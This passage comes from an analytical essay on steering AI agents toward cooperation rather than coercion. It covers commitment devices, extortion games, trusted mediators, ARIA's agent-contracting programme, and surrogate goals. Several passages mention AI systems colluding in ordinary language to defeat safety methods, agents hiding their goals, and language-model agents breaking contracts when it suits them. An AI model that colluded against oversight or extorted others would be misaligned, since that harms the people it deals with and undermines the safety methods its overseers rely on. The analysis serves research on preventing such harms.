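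A more sweeping objection is that order makes little difference because people will eventually develop everything that is both possible and important. Bostrom calls this premise the technology completion conjecture. It may be true, but the order can still affect what happens in the meantime. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

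The first technology to arrive can also shape standards and laws for later ones, and protection added late often works badly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. Military resentment delayed the locks for years, and the services may have set the codes to all zeros.

Some people would rather speed up all progress. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a simple model in which this makes the world safer. Large organisations use the newest science for defence, while the danger comes from small groups that trail them by a fixed number of years. If the lag is ten years, the large organisations are 22% ahead when capabilities grow by 2% a year and 48% ahead when they grow by 4%. Faster science therefore improves the ratio of defence to attack, even if most discoveries help attackers. If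 AI gave the small groups half of what they lacked, these leads would shrink to 10% and 19%, but faster growth would still help.

The model fits terrorism better than coercion by AI agents. A company or government at the frontier can use its lead to threaten everyone behind it, and faster progress would increase that lead too. The order in which abilities are developed matters more when the strongest party is likely to be the one making threats.

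### Would the work happen anyway?

Companies that sell negotiating agents already have good commercial reasons to make them perceptive, persuasive and reliable, so a charity that funds the same improvements may change very little.

The Foundation tries to avoid this by looking for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support. According to its *Research Grants 2025* call, work aimed at commercially valuable results or patents is unlikely to receive money because it can usually attract other funding. That still leaves plenty of work to fund, because a company earns money from getting its customers good deals but has much less reason to protect other people from threats those customers might make, or to publish a measure of how well its agent extorts.

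*Cooperative AI*, written by a Foundation staff member, draws a broader conclusion. Its author thought the abilities needed for cooperation sounded dangerous on first reading a list of them, and still does. But since other developers are building these abilities anyway, the author believes the field should focus more on studying them as they emerge, and on finding ways to encourage beneficial uses and suppress harmful ones, than on advancing them.

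This is a good reason to study abilities that already exist, but a weaker one for creating new ones. If a company would have released a method next month, publishing it today adds only a month of danger, but also only a month of benefit. The claim that others will build something anyway also has to be true of the particular method, because a general trend towards more capable agents does not show that anyone else was close to discovering a new way to extort them.

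### The case for advancing cooperation broadly

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in cooperative competence tend to make the world better off on balance, even though they may well bring some coercive skill with them. If this is right, all this sorting is less necessary. They give three reasons: cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, and larger cooperative groups have tended to succeed in evolution and history.

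#### Direct gains and harm to outsiders

Cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, so any harm must fall on outsiders or come from later effects. Dafoe and colleagues think it plausible that the direct gains will often exceed this harm, but the harm can be greater, as in price-fixing.

Suppose two shops sell an item that costs them 4. Competition keeps the price at 5, and 100 customers each buy one, so the shops make a combined profit of 100. If the shops agree to charge 8, only 60 customers buy, but the combined profit rises to 240. Those 60 customers pay 180 more in total. The other 40 go without, and if the most they would each have paid is spread evenly between 5 and 8, they lose another 60 in total.

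| | Price of 5 | Price of 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops' combined profit | 100 | 240 | +140 |
| Loss to customers | – | 240 | −240 |
| Everyone together | | | −100 |

The shops cooperate perfectly, but society is worse off by 100. Dafoe and colleagues cite research suggesting that pricing software might learn to collude this way without firms communicating explicitly. They also mention criminals who cooperate through cryptocurrencies and online reputation systems, and countries that endanger their rivals by becoming more united.

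A defender of the hypothesis could answer that the customers are not yet good at cooperating. A cartel would cost them 240 and earn the shops only 140, so the customers could pay the shops 190 to keep the price at 5, and both sides would be 50 better off than under the cartel. This is why the hypothesis requires that many people share the gains. But the customers would still be 190 worse off than under competition, merely because the shops had threatened to collude. Competition law serves them better by making one kind of cooperation harder.

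The Cooperative AI Foundation concedes that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion, so a designer cannot simply build agents that cooperate but never collude. Both involve agents coordinating for mutual benefit, and people use the word "collusion" when they object to the result. However, the Foundation defines a cooperative capability in terms of social welfare, which includes the welfare of people outside the agreement, such as the customers of firms that collude.

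Collusion between AI systems could also defeat safety methods. A reader raised this danger in reply to *Cooperative AI*, and the author agreed, pointing out that the Foundation's grant call at the time prioritized detecting and preventing collusion.

#### Do coercive gains cancel out?

Dafoe and colleagues expect that if everyone becomes better at both making and resisting demands, what each party gains and loses through coercion should roughly balance, while the gains from cooperation add up. They acknowledge that this argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth.

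Suppose better cooperation is worth 10 to each of two agents. An agent that is better at coercion can take 15 from the other, and if either carries out a destructive threat, each loses 200.

| What changes | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Both improve at cooperation and coercion, and coercion only moves wealth | +10 | +10 |
| Both improve at cooperation, but only Row improves at coercion | +25 | −5 |
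| Both improve at both, with a 2% chance that a destructive threat goes ahead | +6 | +6 |
| The same, with a 10% chance | −10 | −10 |

With unequal access, Column ends up worse off even though it has become better at cooperating. The hypothesis covers only gains that many people share, so this result doesn't refute it. But a new ability usually reaches some people first, which limits what the hypothesis can justify. The contract experiments of Tewolde and colleagues showed how unequally models can profit from the same opportunities. If access to good agents depends on money, gains in competence may stay unequal for a long time.

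Destructive threats are the more serious difficulty, because when two sides both carry out their threats, the harms do not cancel. Dafoe and colleagues reply that deterrence can keep such threats from being carried out. They point out that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive so far, because leaders who have them treat each other with more restraint. No state has used one in war since 1945. But even if the chance of nuclear war had been 3.6% every year, the chance of going 81 years without one would still have been about one in twenty. The record therefore cannot rule out a yearly risk that would make nuclear war very likely within a century. It also comes from a few states with expensive arsenals, whereas software can spread to anyone.

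Being better able to make binding commitments can do harm even when both sides gain the ability equally and neither wants to hurt the other. In Pei's single-round model, bargaining failed more often when both agents could lock in their demands more easily. Chess training is a poor comparison because improving both players does not usually leave both worse off.

#### The growth of cooperative groups

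The historical argument starts with the major transitions in evolution, in which simple cells combined into complex ones, complex cells into bodies, and individuals into colonies and societies. In human history, tribes gave way to cities, then to larger states and global trade. Dafoe and colleagues infer that large cooperative structures seem to outdo smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones, so better cooperative abilities may favour larger and more inclusive cooperation in future.

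This is evidence that large groups can last and spread, but it is weaker evidence that their members are better off. Multicellular bodies, for example, count as successful groups even though most of their cells no longer reproduce independently. Many states grew by conquest, so coercion may explain part of the growth that the argument attributes to cooperation. Rivalry between groups, which Dafoe and colleagues themselves emphasise, may also explain part of it. A trend towards larger groups is also compatible with terrible wars along the way, and a large state can fight a much larger war than a tribe can.

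Human institutions also had centuries to adapt as societies grew, whereas developers can copy a new bargaining ability into millions of agents in a day. Cooperation may have eventually prevailed in the past partly because no single failure could destroy everyone.

The hypothesis is therefore most convincing where the parties are roughly equal, the worst coercion only transfers wealth, and outsiders can protect themselves. These conditions may hold in much of ordinary commerce, but they do not hold in a dispute between states with weapons that could destroy each other, where the case for being selective is much stronger. Dafoe and colleagues also ask which abilities help cooperation more than coercion, so they do not treat their hypothesis as a reason to stop being selective. Allan Dafoe also co-wrote the 2022 paper on differential technology development.

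### What funders and researchers do

In its 2025 call, now closed, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave the highest priority to understanding and measuring what AI systems can do, and tend to do, in cooperation problems. It was less interested in agents that share a single goal, because it believes the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives. The Foundation's grants up to that point ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000.

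The Cooperative AI Foundation's description of one of its priority areas, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, treats several of the five premises as open questions. It asks for rigorous arguments about whether particular abilities are desirable in AI systems, and for measures that separate desirable uses from undesirable ones. It also invites studies of what happens when some agents are more capable than others, and of how these abilities arise in training, provided the training studies aim at general causal conclusions. Work on whether differential development is possible can look at an ability's overall effect on cooperation or at its effect in a particular setting. A convincing negative answer would also be valuable, because it would give the Foundation reason to fund defences and institutions instead.

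The Cooperative AI Foundation's course advises researchers to consider the risks every time they choose a direction or decide whether to publish. The Foundation does not publish a list of safe and unsafe topics. Because publication is often irreversible, it recommends leaning towards caution and asking colleagues who care about safety. Students on the course practise by looking for possible harms in the papers they have just read.

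Research groups have good reason to consult others before publishing a dangerous method. Suppose ten groups each discover the same method for making threats credible, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group judges this correctly 90% of the time. If they decide independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes. Bostrom and others call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the same effect is a blessing when the project is beneficial. If ten funders each have only a 20% chance of recognising a good defence, there is an 89% chance that at least one funds it. Independent decisions therefore work well for funding defences but not for publishing dangerous methods. Dual-use methods are harder to handle because people may disagree about which case applies, and a group that consults only like-minded colleagues will probably repeat its own mistake.

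A more ambitious plan would apply differential progress to whole AI systems. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, criticises proposals to place all frontier AI development under one international project, because this would hold back the most helpful abilities along with the most dangerous. The note would instead give the project a monopoly only on very large training runs that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could continue other AI development, and governments would encourage the most helpful abilities with grants, prizes and commitments to buy the results.

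The helpful abilities on Forethought's list include forecasting, policy advice and finding trades or treaties that benefit both sides. Its author thinks the United States would gain if its rivals also had AI that could find such treaties. Dafoe and colleagues reason similarly about widely shared competence.

Even this ability is dual-use, because an AI system has to learn the least that each side would accept in order to find a treaty that both prefer to war. In the dispute over a prize worth 100, a neutral mediator could use that information to propose 70 for A, but if B controlled the system, B could offer A its minimum of 60 and keep the rest. Governments would therefore have to decide whether to pay for a treaty-finding system, who controls it and what it may reveal.

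The author also mentions that the restrictions might miss a dangerous ability and that third parties might retrain a permitted model to do something prohibited. A reader asked how anyone could draw a clear line around AI that automates AI research, which becomes harder as general-purpose models do more of that work. On the broader problem, the author argues that a line can be enforceable without being precise, as with laws against financial fraud, and that the benefits of helpful AI may justify accepting slightly more danger from other AI.

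## Kinds of commitment that may favour cooperation

A general commitment device makes both promises and threats more credible, but designers could build narrower devices that work better for promises than for threats, or find ways to create trust without commitment power. To judge each proposal, we need to know which threats it blocks, what honest users lose by it, and how a coercer might get around it.

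### Commitments that need everyone's consent

Dafoe and colleagues ask whether multilateral commitment devices, such as legal contracts, might favour cooperation over coercion. The argument is that nobody consents to being threatened. In the threat game, a deposit bound the threatener to punish a refusal, so the target paid 40. If the deposit became binding only once the target also signed, the target would not sign. The threatener would then prefer to walk away after a refusal, so the target could safely refuse. Requiring both signatures would not prevent a ceasefire, because both sides gain by signing.

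Requiring consent can help even when nobody makes a threat. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that players will not reach cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each can commit to paying the other without the other's consent. In the border war, suppose each side promises to pay the other 2.1 for holding fire. Both then hold fire, the payments cancel out, and each gets 3. But Row can do better with different promises. It promises to pay Column 10 if Row holds fire, which makes attacking better for Row. It also promises to pay Column 1.1 if Column holds fire under attack. Column now gets 1.1 by holding fire and 1 by fighting back, so it holds fire and Row ends up with 3.9.

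If payments needed both signatures, Column could reject these terms. Each side would then get 1, so Row would lose 2.9 and Column only 0.1. Column would therefore be in a good position to ask for more, although it would not be guaranteed a fair share.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, the researcher Anni Leskelä finds a similar asymmetry in verification. Other agents may have to work hard to check whether a complex AI system will keep its commitments. A trading partner has a reason to do this work, but the target of a threat can decline. Simple devices are an exception, since anyone can see what a bomb with a timer will do. Declining also doesn't always protect the target, because it gives in whenever it thinks the threat is more than 40% likely to be real, and refusing to check doesn't change that estimate.

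A consent rule would prevent honest users from making some useful commitments. A target can defend itself by visibly committing to refuse threats, but no threatener would consent to that commitment. An aggressor also wouldn't consent to its neighbour's commitment to retaliate.

Consent is also harder to get from larger groups. If ten parties are each 95% likely to agree, independently, all ten agree only 60% of the time. Each party can also hold out for a larger share. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes negotiations among five language model agents, one of which may be a covert adversary. A deal needs only four votes, so the adversary cannot block it alone, but four agents can also agree on a deal that harms the fifth. Consent was less of an obstacle in the smaller games studied by Tewolde and colleagues. In most of these games, every player approved at least one proposed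 contract or mediator 70 to 90% of the time.

A coercer can get round the rule by obtaining consent under duress. The ransomware attackers described earlier could charge no more than 30 for files worth 100, because victims doubted they would get the files back. Victims would readily sign a contract that released the ransom only if the key worked, and the attackers could then charge almost 100.

Parties can also consent to an agreement that harms someone else. Both shops agreed to fix their prices, and their customers paid more as a result. Schelling's house buyer and the friend both consented to their bet, but the owner of the house did not. Similarly, a threatener could sign a contract to pay an accomplice if the threatener fails to punish a refusal. To prevent this, the rule would have to require consent from everyone a commitment affects. But almost any commitment affects somebody else,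 and few people would want a new bakery to need its competitors' permission before signing a lease.

The distinction between unilateral and multilateral commitments is also blurred. A ban on unilateral commitments would forbid the National Popular Vote compact, a joint agreement made up of separate state laws. Such a set of commitments can also affect people who have no say in it. States outside the compact cannot veto it, even though it changes how much their electors matter. Three gangs could use the same structure, each committing to attack any shop that refuses to pay, provided the other two do the same.

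### Limits on what agents may commit to

Courts already enforce some commitments and not others, depending on their content. Leskelä remarks that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages unless the ransom arrives. English and American courts will usually set aside a contract that someone signed because of an unlawful threat, and they do not enforce agreements to commit crimes or fix prices. They are also reluctant to enforce penalties far larger than the loss being compensated, so a court might well refuse to make the house buyer pay $100,000 to a friend who had lost nothing.

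Courts can do this by refusing to enforce threats, without preventing anyone from making them. Similarly, whoever runs a commitment device for AI agents, such as an escrow service, could refuse to accept extortionate commitments.

Leskelä imagines a more ambitious version, in which several AI systems together build an arbitrator far more capable than any of them. It would examine an agent and tell the others whether the agent intends to keep its word, but would not punish anyone. Leskelä suggests adding minimal rules against aggression so that nobody can use the arbitrator for extortion. Most participants should want such rules, because extortion destroys value on average.

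The arbitrator might need enormous computing power, since understanding a mind can be difficult even for a much more capable one. Leskelä gives the example of a worm with only 302 neurons, whose workings researchers still mostly did not understand after years of effort. The agents would have to supply the arbitrator's resources from what they gain by cooperating. They might need it only during an unstable early period, by the end of which they would have made their most valuable agreements.

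An arbitrator would also need a way to recognise threats. It could reject any commitment that might require an agent to harm another party at a loss to itself. This rule would block the threatener, who loses 10 by punishing a refusal while the target loses 100. But it would also block the neighbour who deterred an aggressor from seizing its land, because that commitment to retaliate had the same payoffs. To allow one and forbid the other, the arbitrator has to know who owns the land, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline. If it forbids both, honest users can no longer deter attacks.

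A coercer could also divide a threat into parts that look harmless separately. Suppose one contract schedules the unconditional publication of a target's private documents for Friday, and another offers to sell a cancellation for 40. The first contains no demand, and the second looks like an ordinary sale. Alternatively, the coercer could move to a blockchain that accepts any code.

Limits on sophisticated devices would do little about crude threats. According to Leskelä, simple automatic devices suit destructive threats but may be unable to represent complex trade agreements. However, Hammond and colleagues worry that AI could make coercion more common by letting people attach credible threats to complicated demands. A timer is enough to enforce a demand for 40 by Friday, but enforcing a demand that a country follow a certain trade policy for ten years requires a system that can judge compliance,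 and whoever runs that system can refuse the job.

### Human override and renegotiation

A person with the power to cancel a commitment can stop it from doing harm by mistake. Hammond and colleagues want to keep people involved in high-stakes decisions, and point to existing efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command. The two agents that had committed to stop cooperating forever after a single defection had only a 37% chance of cooperating for 100 rounds, because of false alarms. If human reviewers caught nine out of ten false alarms, the chance would rise to 90%.

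But the owner of a committed agent will often want to cancel the commitment when it matters most. A threatener's owner would save 10 by not punishing a refusal, and Row's owner would gain 2 by breaking the ceasefire. How much this weakens a commitment depends on how likely others think the owner is to cancel it.

The target of a threat refuses once it thinks an override is more than 60% likely, because its expected loss from refusing is then below the 40 it would lose by complying. In the border war, Column stops holding fire once it thinks Row's owner is more than 67% likely to order an attack, because holding fire then gets it less than 1 on average and it can get 1 by fighting. With these numbers, the possibility of override weakens the promise and the threat about equally. But the threatener can make up for this, as for any other doubt, by threatening something worse. Someone making a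 promise can also offer more, but then has to provide more when the promise works.

A one-way override might favour promises. Row's owner could keep the power to stop its forces from firing but give up the power to make them fire. The promise to hold fire would then be as firm as before. Row's commitment to fight back would also survive, because its owner would have no reason to intervene when Row gets 1 by fighting back and 0 by holding fire. A threat to shell a city would be much weaker if shelling it hurt Row too, because the owner would then have a reason to stop it.

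Honest users would lose some deterrence. In the land dispute, the neighbour loses 10 by retaliating, so its owner might call the retaliation off. An override that can only stop actions also cannot prevent harm from inaction, as when ransomware attackers withhold the key. A coercer can build a system without an override unless someone checks. Even an honest operator may fail to use an override, as happened with the missile defence system in Iraq.

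Renegotiation is less drastic, because it changes a commitment only if the parties agree. Suppose a seller has agreed to a price of 40 for goods that the buyer values at 50, and the seller's costs then jump from 30 to 80. If the seller delivers, it loses 40 and the buyer gains 10. If it instead pays the buyer 20 to cancel, it loses only 20 and the buyer gains 20. But a party can also abuse the right to renegotiate. For example, a builder halfway through a new roof might invent a problem and demand more money. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for research on algorithms that can renegotiate fairly and openly.

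Renegotiation doesn't get rid of threats. Suppose a target has refused to pay 40, and the device will cancel the punishment only if both sides agree. Carrying out the punishment would cost the two of them 110 in total. If they share the saving equally, the target pays 45 for the cancellation, which is more than the threatener first demanded.

Language model agents may need renegotiation more than people do, because they write incomplete contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that agents left out contingencies they could have expressed in ordinary language. They also got less value from their contracts than a simple rule-based negotiator that makes concessions, and broke contracts when it suited them. The paper concludes that agents will need real outside incentives to comply, and leaves renegotiation and arbitration to future work.

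### Reputation, identifiers and liability

Hammond and colleagues also want norms and institutions that create trust without commitment devices, including agent identifiers, reputation systems and rules on who is liable for the harm an agent does. They accept that an agent could build a reputation for carrying out threats, but argue that this may often be less viable than a reputation for keeping promises, because an agent that carries out its threats has to bear the losses this causes it and also escape punishment.

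The losses from carrying out threats are a weak obstacle by themselves. Suppose nobody believes a threatener until it has punished five refusals, losing 10 each time. Two payments of 40 more than make up for the 50 it has lost. Now suppose an honest agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to cooperate with five partners who defect before anyone will trust it. It gets 0 each time instead of 1, so it loses 5, and it needs three rounds of mutual cooperation, each gaining it 2, to recover. The threatener also has an advantage later, because once people believe its threats it seldom has to carry one out, whereas the honest agent has to keep its promises every time.

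The risk of punishment matters much more. The table shows what happens if the threatener has a 20% chance of losing 200 for each offence, an average loss of 40.

| What the authorities punish | Loss while building the reputation | Payments of 40 needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 2 |
| Each threat carried out | 250 | 7 |
| Each threat made | 250 | Never recovers |

Hammond and colleagues' argument therefore works in a marketplace where victims report threats and courts can reach the people who make them. It is much weaker for states, which may have no authority above them, and for ransomware gangs, which can keep a recognisable name while their members stay hidden.

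An agent identifier that stays the same from deal to deal without revealing the agent's owner would let an extortionist build a reputation without being exposed to punishment. Linking each identifier to a legally liable owner avoids this, but honest users then lose some privacy. Hammond and colleagues hope that cryptography can reduce this loss, for example by letting monitors run computations on encrypted data.

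Liability has its own loopholes. A coercer could run its agent through a company with no assets, leaving a court nothing to take. Requiring a deposit or insurance would help, but would also keep out some honest owners who cannot afford it. An owner might also argue that it could not have stopped the agent because the agent was bound. The law could rule out this excuse by making owners answerable for the decision to bind the agent.

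Agents could also create false reputations by vouching for one another or for an accomplice. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, warns that collusion is harder to detect when agents can arrange it in ordinary language, because they do not need a special technical channel.

Current models also make poor use of reputation, which was the weakest mechanism in the experiments of Tewolde and colleagues. In the first round, before anyone had a record, the models other than Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners 50 to 100% of the time in two of the four games. In tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation worked better when further rounds were less likely, even though a good reputation should be worth less in that case. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* uses the term "trust–agreement gap" for the value that agents miss when they negotiate without making full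 use of the information they have about whom to trust.

### Trusted mediators

A mediator can help parties who do not trust each other make agreements and, unlike a blockchain, can refuse to support a threat. In an example from Leskelä, agents A and B trust each other because they share many components, and B and C trust each other because of their shared history. A and C have no such basis for trust, but they can verify their agreements through B. If A wanted C to believe a threat, B could refuse to vouch for it.

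*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) tested a language model as a confidential mediator between two real parties. The model talks briefly with the parties, works out what each wants and proposes a binding replacement for their deal, which takes effect only if both accept. The researchers knew of no earlier published study of this arrangement. Requiring consent makes it hard for the mediator to impose a bad deal on anyone, but the replacement is judged against the existing deal. If one party obtained that deal by extortion, a replacement could benefit both while preserving most of the extortionist's gains.

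Honest users have to reveal their interests to the mediator, and a leak would show the other side how little they would accept. They also have to be willing to rely on the mediator. Tewolde and colleagues found that the two weakest models they tested often failed to delegate their moves even to the mediator the players had chosen.

A coercer could bribe or impersonate a mediator, or ask it to confirm a fact instead of a threat. For example, a mediator that refuses to deliver a ransom demand might still certify that someone holds a working key to the victim's files, and the victim can infer the threat from that.

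### What people have built by the end of 2026

Work on secure contracts between agents is further along than work on keeping extortion out of them. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out a British research programme to build infrastructure for agents to make contracts with one another "securely, programmatically, at scale, and without intermediaries". ARIA uses "contract" broadly, to include security protocols. In one of its examples, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents a pollution fee for entering their street. In another, a lender proves that it has deleted an applicant's financial history after making its decision. ARIA counts credible commitments among the things agents can do that people cannot, including verifiably erasing memories, changing their goals and giving up options.

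ARIA wants to avoid intermediaries because a shared platform can control everyone's identity, set the rules, charge fees and see every transaction. These are real drawbacks for honest users, but an intermediary can also refuse to enforce an extortionate contract. Without an intermediary, the protocols themselves would have to include any limits on such contracts, and coercers could look for a protocol that lacked them.

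The plan's safety concerns include surveillance, leaks, unequal access and agents using cryptography to collude against people, but not extortion. The February 2026 version dropped game theory as a core part of the research, although ARIA says it is still interested in the subject. One remaining research question is when abilities such as credible commitment provably expand the outcomes that agents can reach. The folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues suggests that some of the added outcomes will be bad.

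In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro describes an exploratory project in which language model agents negotiated agreements and enforced them by writing smart contracts. Marro says nobody can undermine this kind of enforcement. If so, it would make promises more credible but also prevent a human from cancelling a mistaken commitment. The project involved two agents at a time, and Marro would like to extend the approach to groups of up to a thousand.

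The programme has nearly £50 million. ARIA (2026) invited applications by 24 March for grants of £100,000 to £3 million, and planned to support three research centres and 8 to 18 other teams. Schmidt Sciences and its partners cite the plan as one of three inspirations for their own call, which closed in August, with decisions expected in the autumn. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* proposes a broader research agenda for finding out which mechanisms work in practice and why.

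The main test of ARIA's tools will be the Arena, a physical site in Britain where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments and selling real products. ARIA first planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* page now says early 2027. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. Under the February plan, a red team's agent succeeds by making another agent break its security policy, for instance by leaking data. If a red team extorted money from an agent without making it leak anything, the team would get credit only if paying broke the agent's policy.

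## Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals

Limits on commitment devices prevent agents from making certain commitments. Another approach leaves both sides' demands and threats unchanged but makes failed bargaining less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the first version, surrogate goals, while working there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Oesterheld later developed the more general idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

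### What makes an improvement safe

Rivals have to know what would happen without an ordinary Pareto improvement to recognise it as one, and they may disagree about that. Two drivers in Chicken could toss a coin for who swerves, which would give each an average payoff of 2. But a driver who is sure that the other will swerve expects 3 and would refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that a driver may also pretend to be sure of this to get a better deal.

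*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how to avoid this problem with a story about two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Each commission can send the army to claim the desert or use it only for defence. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

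| | Column claims the desert | Column holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Row claims the desert** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Row holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also raise no armies and send only their leaders to make the claim. If both did this, each would get 1 instead of −3. But a country without an army gets −5 against a country that has one, so neither commission will disarm alone.

The parliaments can solve this by publicly binding their commissions to new instructions, which apply only if both parliaments issue them. Under these instructions, the commissions must not raise armies and must treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were worth −3. They then face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should choose the same way. If both would have claimed the desert, both still claim it, but each country actually gets 1. The other outcomes stay the same.

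Oesterheld and Conitzer call new instructions a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well as under the original ones. The improvement is strict if at least one player has a chance of doing better. Neither parliament has to estimate how likely war was under the original instructions. If each commission would have claimed the desert one time in four, as in the equilibrium where both behave alike, the new instructions raise the average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If war was certain, they raise it from −3 to 1, and if war was impossible, the payoff stays the same.

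This assumes two things about the commissions. They never choose a move when another would be better whatever the opponent does, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is harder to meet in practice, because a commission has to fear a clash it knows is harmless. A parliament could encourage this by tying the commission's pay to the invented payoffs.

### Simulated conflict

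In the dispute over a prize worth 100, A had a 70% chance of winning and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The two sides could agree in advance to simulate the war if their demands clash, and to honour the result.

| If bargaining fails | A's average | B's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real war | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Simulated war | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If the simulation always picks the side that would really have won, both sides gain in every case. The winner gets 100 instead of 90, and the loser gets 0 instead of −10. If they draw lots instead, they gain only on average, but the odds don't have to match those of the war exactly. Both sides do better on average than they would in a war if A's chance of winning the draw is between 60% and 80%.

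The two sides don't have to agree on a fair split either. When A and B used different bargaining solutions, their demands added up to about 117 units, but there were only 100 to divide. They could use a simulated war to decide the dispute without fighting, though it would not settle which solution is fair. They would still need a simulation that both trust, and a way to stop the loser from starting a real war.

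The substitute can still involve conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI agents negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its values, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could agree that if their demands clash, both will try to seize control but neither will use the device. The Center also sees historical precedents in single combat, where two champions fought in place of their armies, and in "counting coup", a practice among Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which warriors won honour by touching an enemy and getting away.

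### Surrogate goals

Suppose the target in the threat game is an AI agent acting for a principal. The principal gives the agent a second goal of preventing the threatener from burning 10 of its own money, and makes the agent care about this as much as about the loss of 100 that the original threat would inflict on the principal. The threatener can then demand 40 and threaten to burn the money. The agent gives in as often as before, but if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the principal loses nothing.

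| Outcome | Threatener | Principal, original threat | Principal, surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | 40 | −40 | −40 |
| The agent refuses and the threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −10 | −100 | 0 |

If half of all such agents refuse, the threatener gains 15 on average from either kind of threat. The principals' average loss falls from 70 to 20.

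With these numbers, the threatener has no reason to switch to the surrogate threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal. If the agent takes a threat to burn 9 as seriously as the original threat, the threatener averages 15.5 by threatening to burn money and 15 by threatening the principal. The threatener might demand slightly more as a result, so the improvement is only approximately safe.

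In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposed an agent that wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres don't normally occur, so the new goal wouldn't distract the agent from its other work. But a threatener who wants to raise the stakes could threaten to make the sphere and also kill the principal. Baumann suggests having the agent consider larger spheres worse, so that the threatener can raise the stakes by threatening to make a larger sphere instead.

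The threatener also has to believe that the agent has the new goal. Once the agent has adopted the goal, it has a reason to hide it, because nobody can exploit a goal they don't know about. It would therefore be easier to announce the goal before adopting it, or to build it into an AI system from the start. The agent may also be tempted to adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the spheres. To prevent this, it would have to commit to keeping the first one.

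The hardest requirement is what Baumann calls threatener-neutrality: the surrogate goal must make threats neither more nor less attractive. A goal that makes threats more attractive encourages extortion, while one that makes them less attractive may lead threateners to punish agents for adopting it, by targeting what the principal really values.

A principal may not know enough about threateners to get this right. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers threateners who alone know how carrying out each threat would affect their reputation or how third parties would react. Suppose a threatener demands 40, half of all agents refuse to pay, and the threatener would lose 60 by carrying out the original threat because the police would pursue it. The threatener would lose 10 on average by threatening the principal, so it makes no threat. But if a surrogate goal lets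 it threaten to burn 10 of its own money instead, which is legal, it gains 15 on average. The principal then loses 20 on average to a threatener that would have made no threat without the surrogate goal.

### Why neither side gains bargaining power

If everything works as intended, each side makes the same demands as before and gives in to the same demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees this as a major advantage over other ways of preventing conflict. Training an agent to demand more makes clashes more likely, and training it to demand less makes it easier to exploit.

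The agents must not let the milder consequences affect how they bargain. Suppose A would lose 5 from fighting and B would lose 25, so that war is worth 65 to A and 5 to B. They can then agree on any split that gives A between 65 and 95, with a midpoint of 80. If both knew that failure to agree would lead only to a simulated war, B could expect 30 without a deal and would refuse to leave A more than 70. A would lose the bargaining advantage it has when war would hurt B more. A therefore has reason to accept the simulation only if B continues to bargain as if the war would be real.

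Surrogate goals leave bargaining power unchanged, so they do not correct injustice. An extortionist collects as much money as before, and a bully can still get an unfair share. Baumann accepts this and notes that principals can combine surrogate goals with other defences.

Oesterheld has also pointed out that even if an agent does better with a surrogate goal than without one, another strategy might be better still. For example, the target in the threat game might do better by visibly committing to refuse every threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to close this gap in the theory by finding changes that improve on any strategy an agent might otherwise have used, not just on one default.

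### Fear of harder bargaining

Agents may refuse a safe Pareto improvement because they expect it to make others more demanding. In the game where each agent demanded 60 or 40, both got nothing if both demanded 60. Suppose the agents agree that each will get 40 instead. If each agent still demands 60 one time in three, its average payoff rises from 40 to about 44.

But demanding 60 is now safe. An agent that demands 60 gets 60 if the other demands 40, and 40 if the other also demands 60, whereas an agent that demands 40 gets 40 either way. If both agents respond by always demanding 60, each gets 40 every time. Each also averaged 40 before the agreement, so harder bargaining has eliminated the whole gain. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, as when people with insurance take less care.

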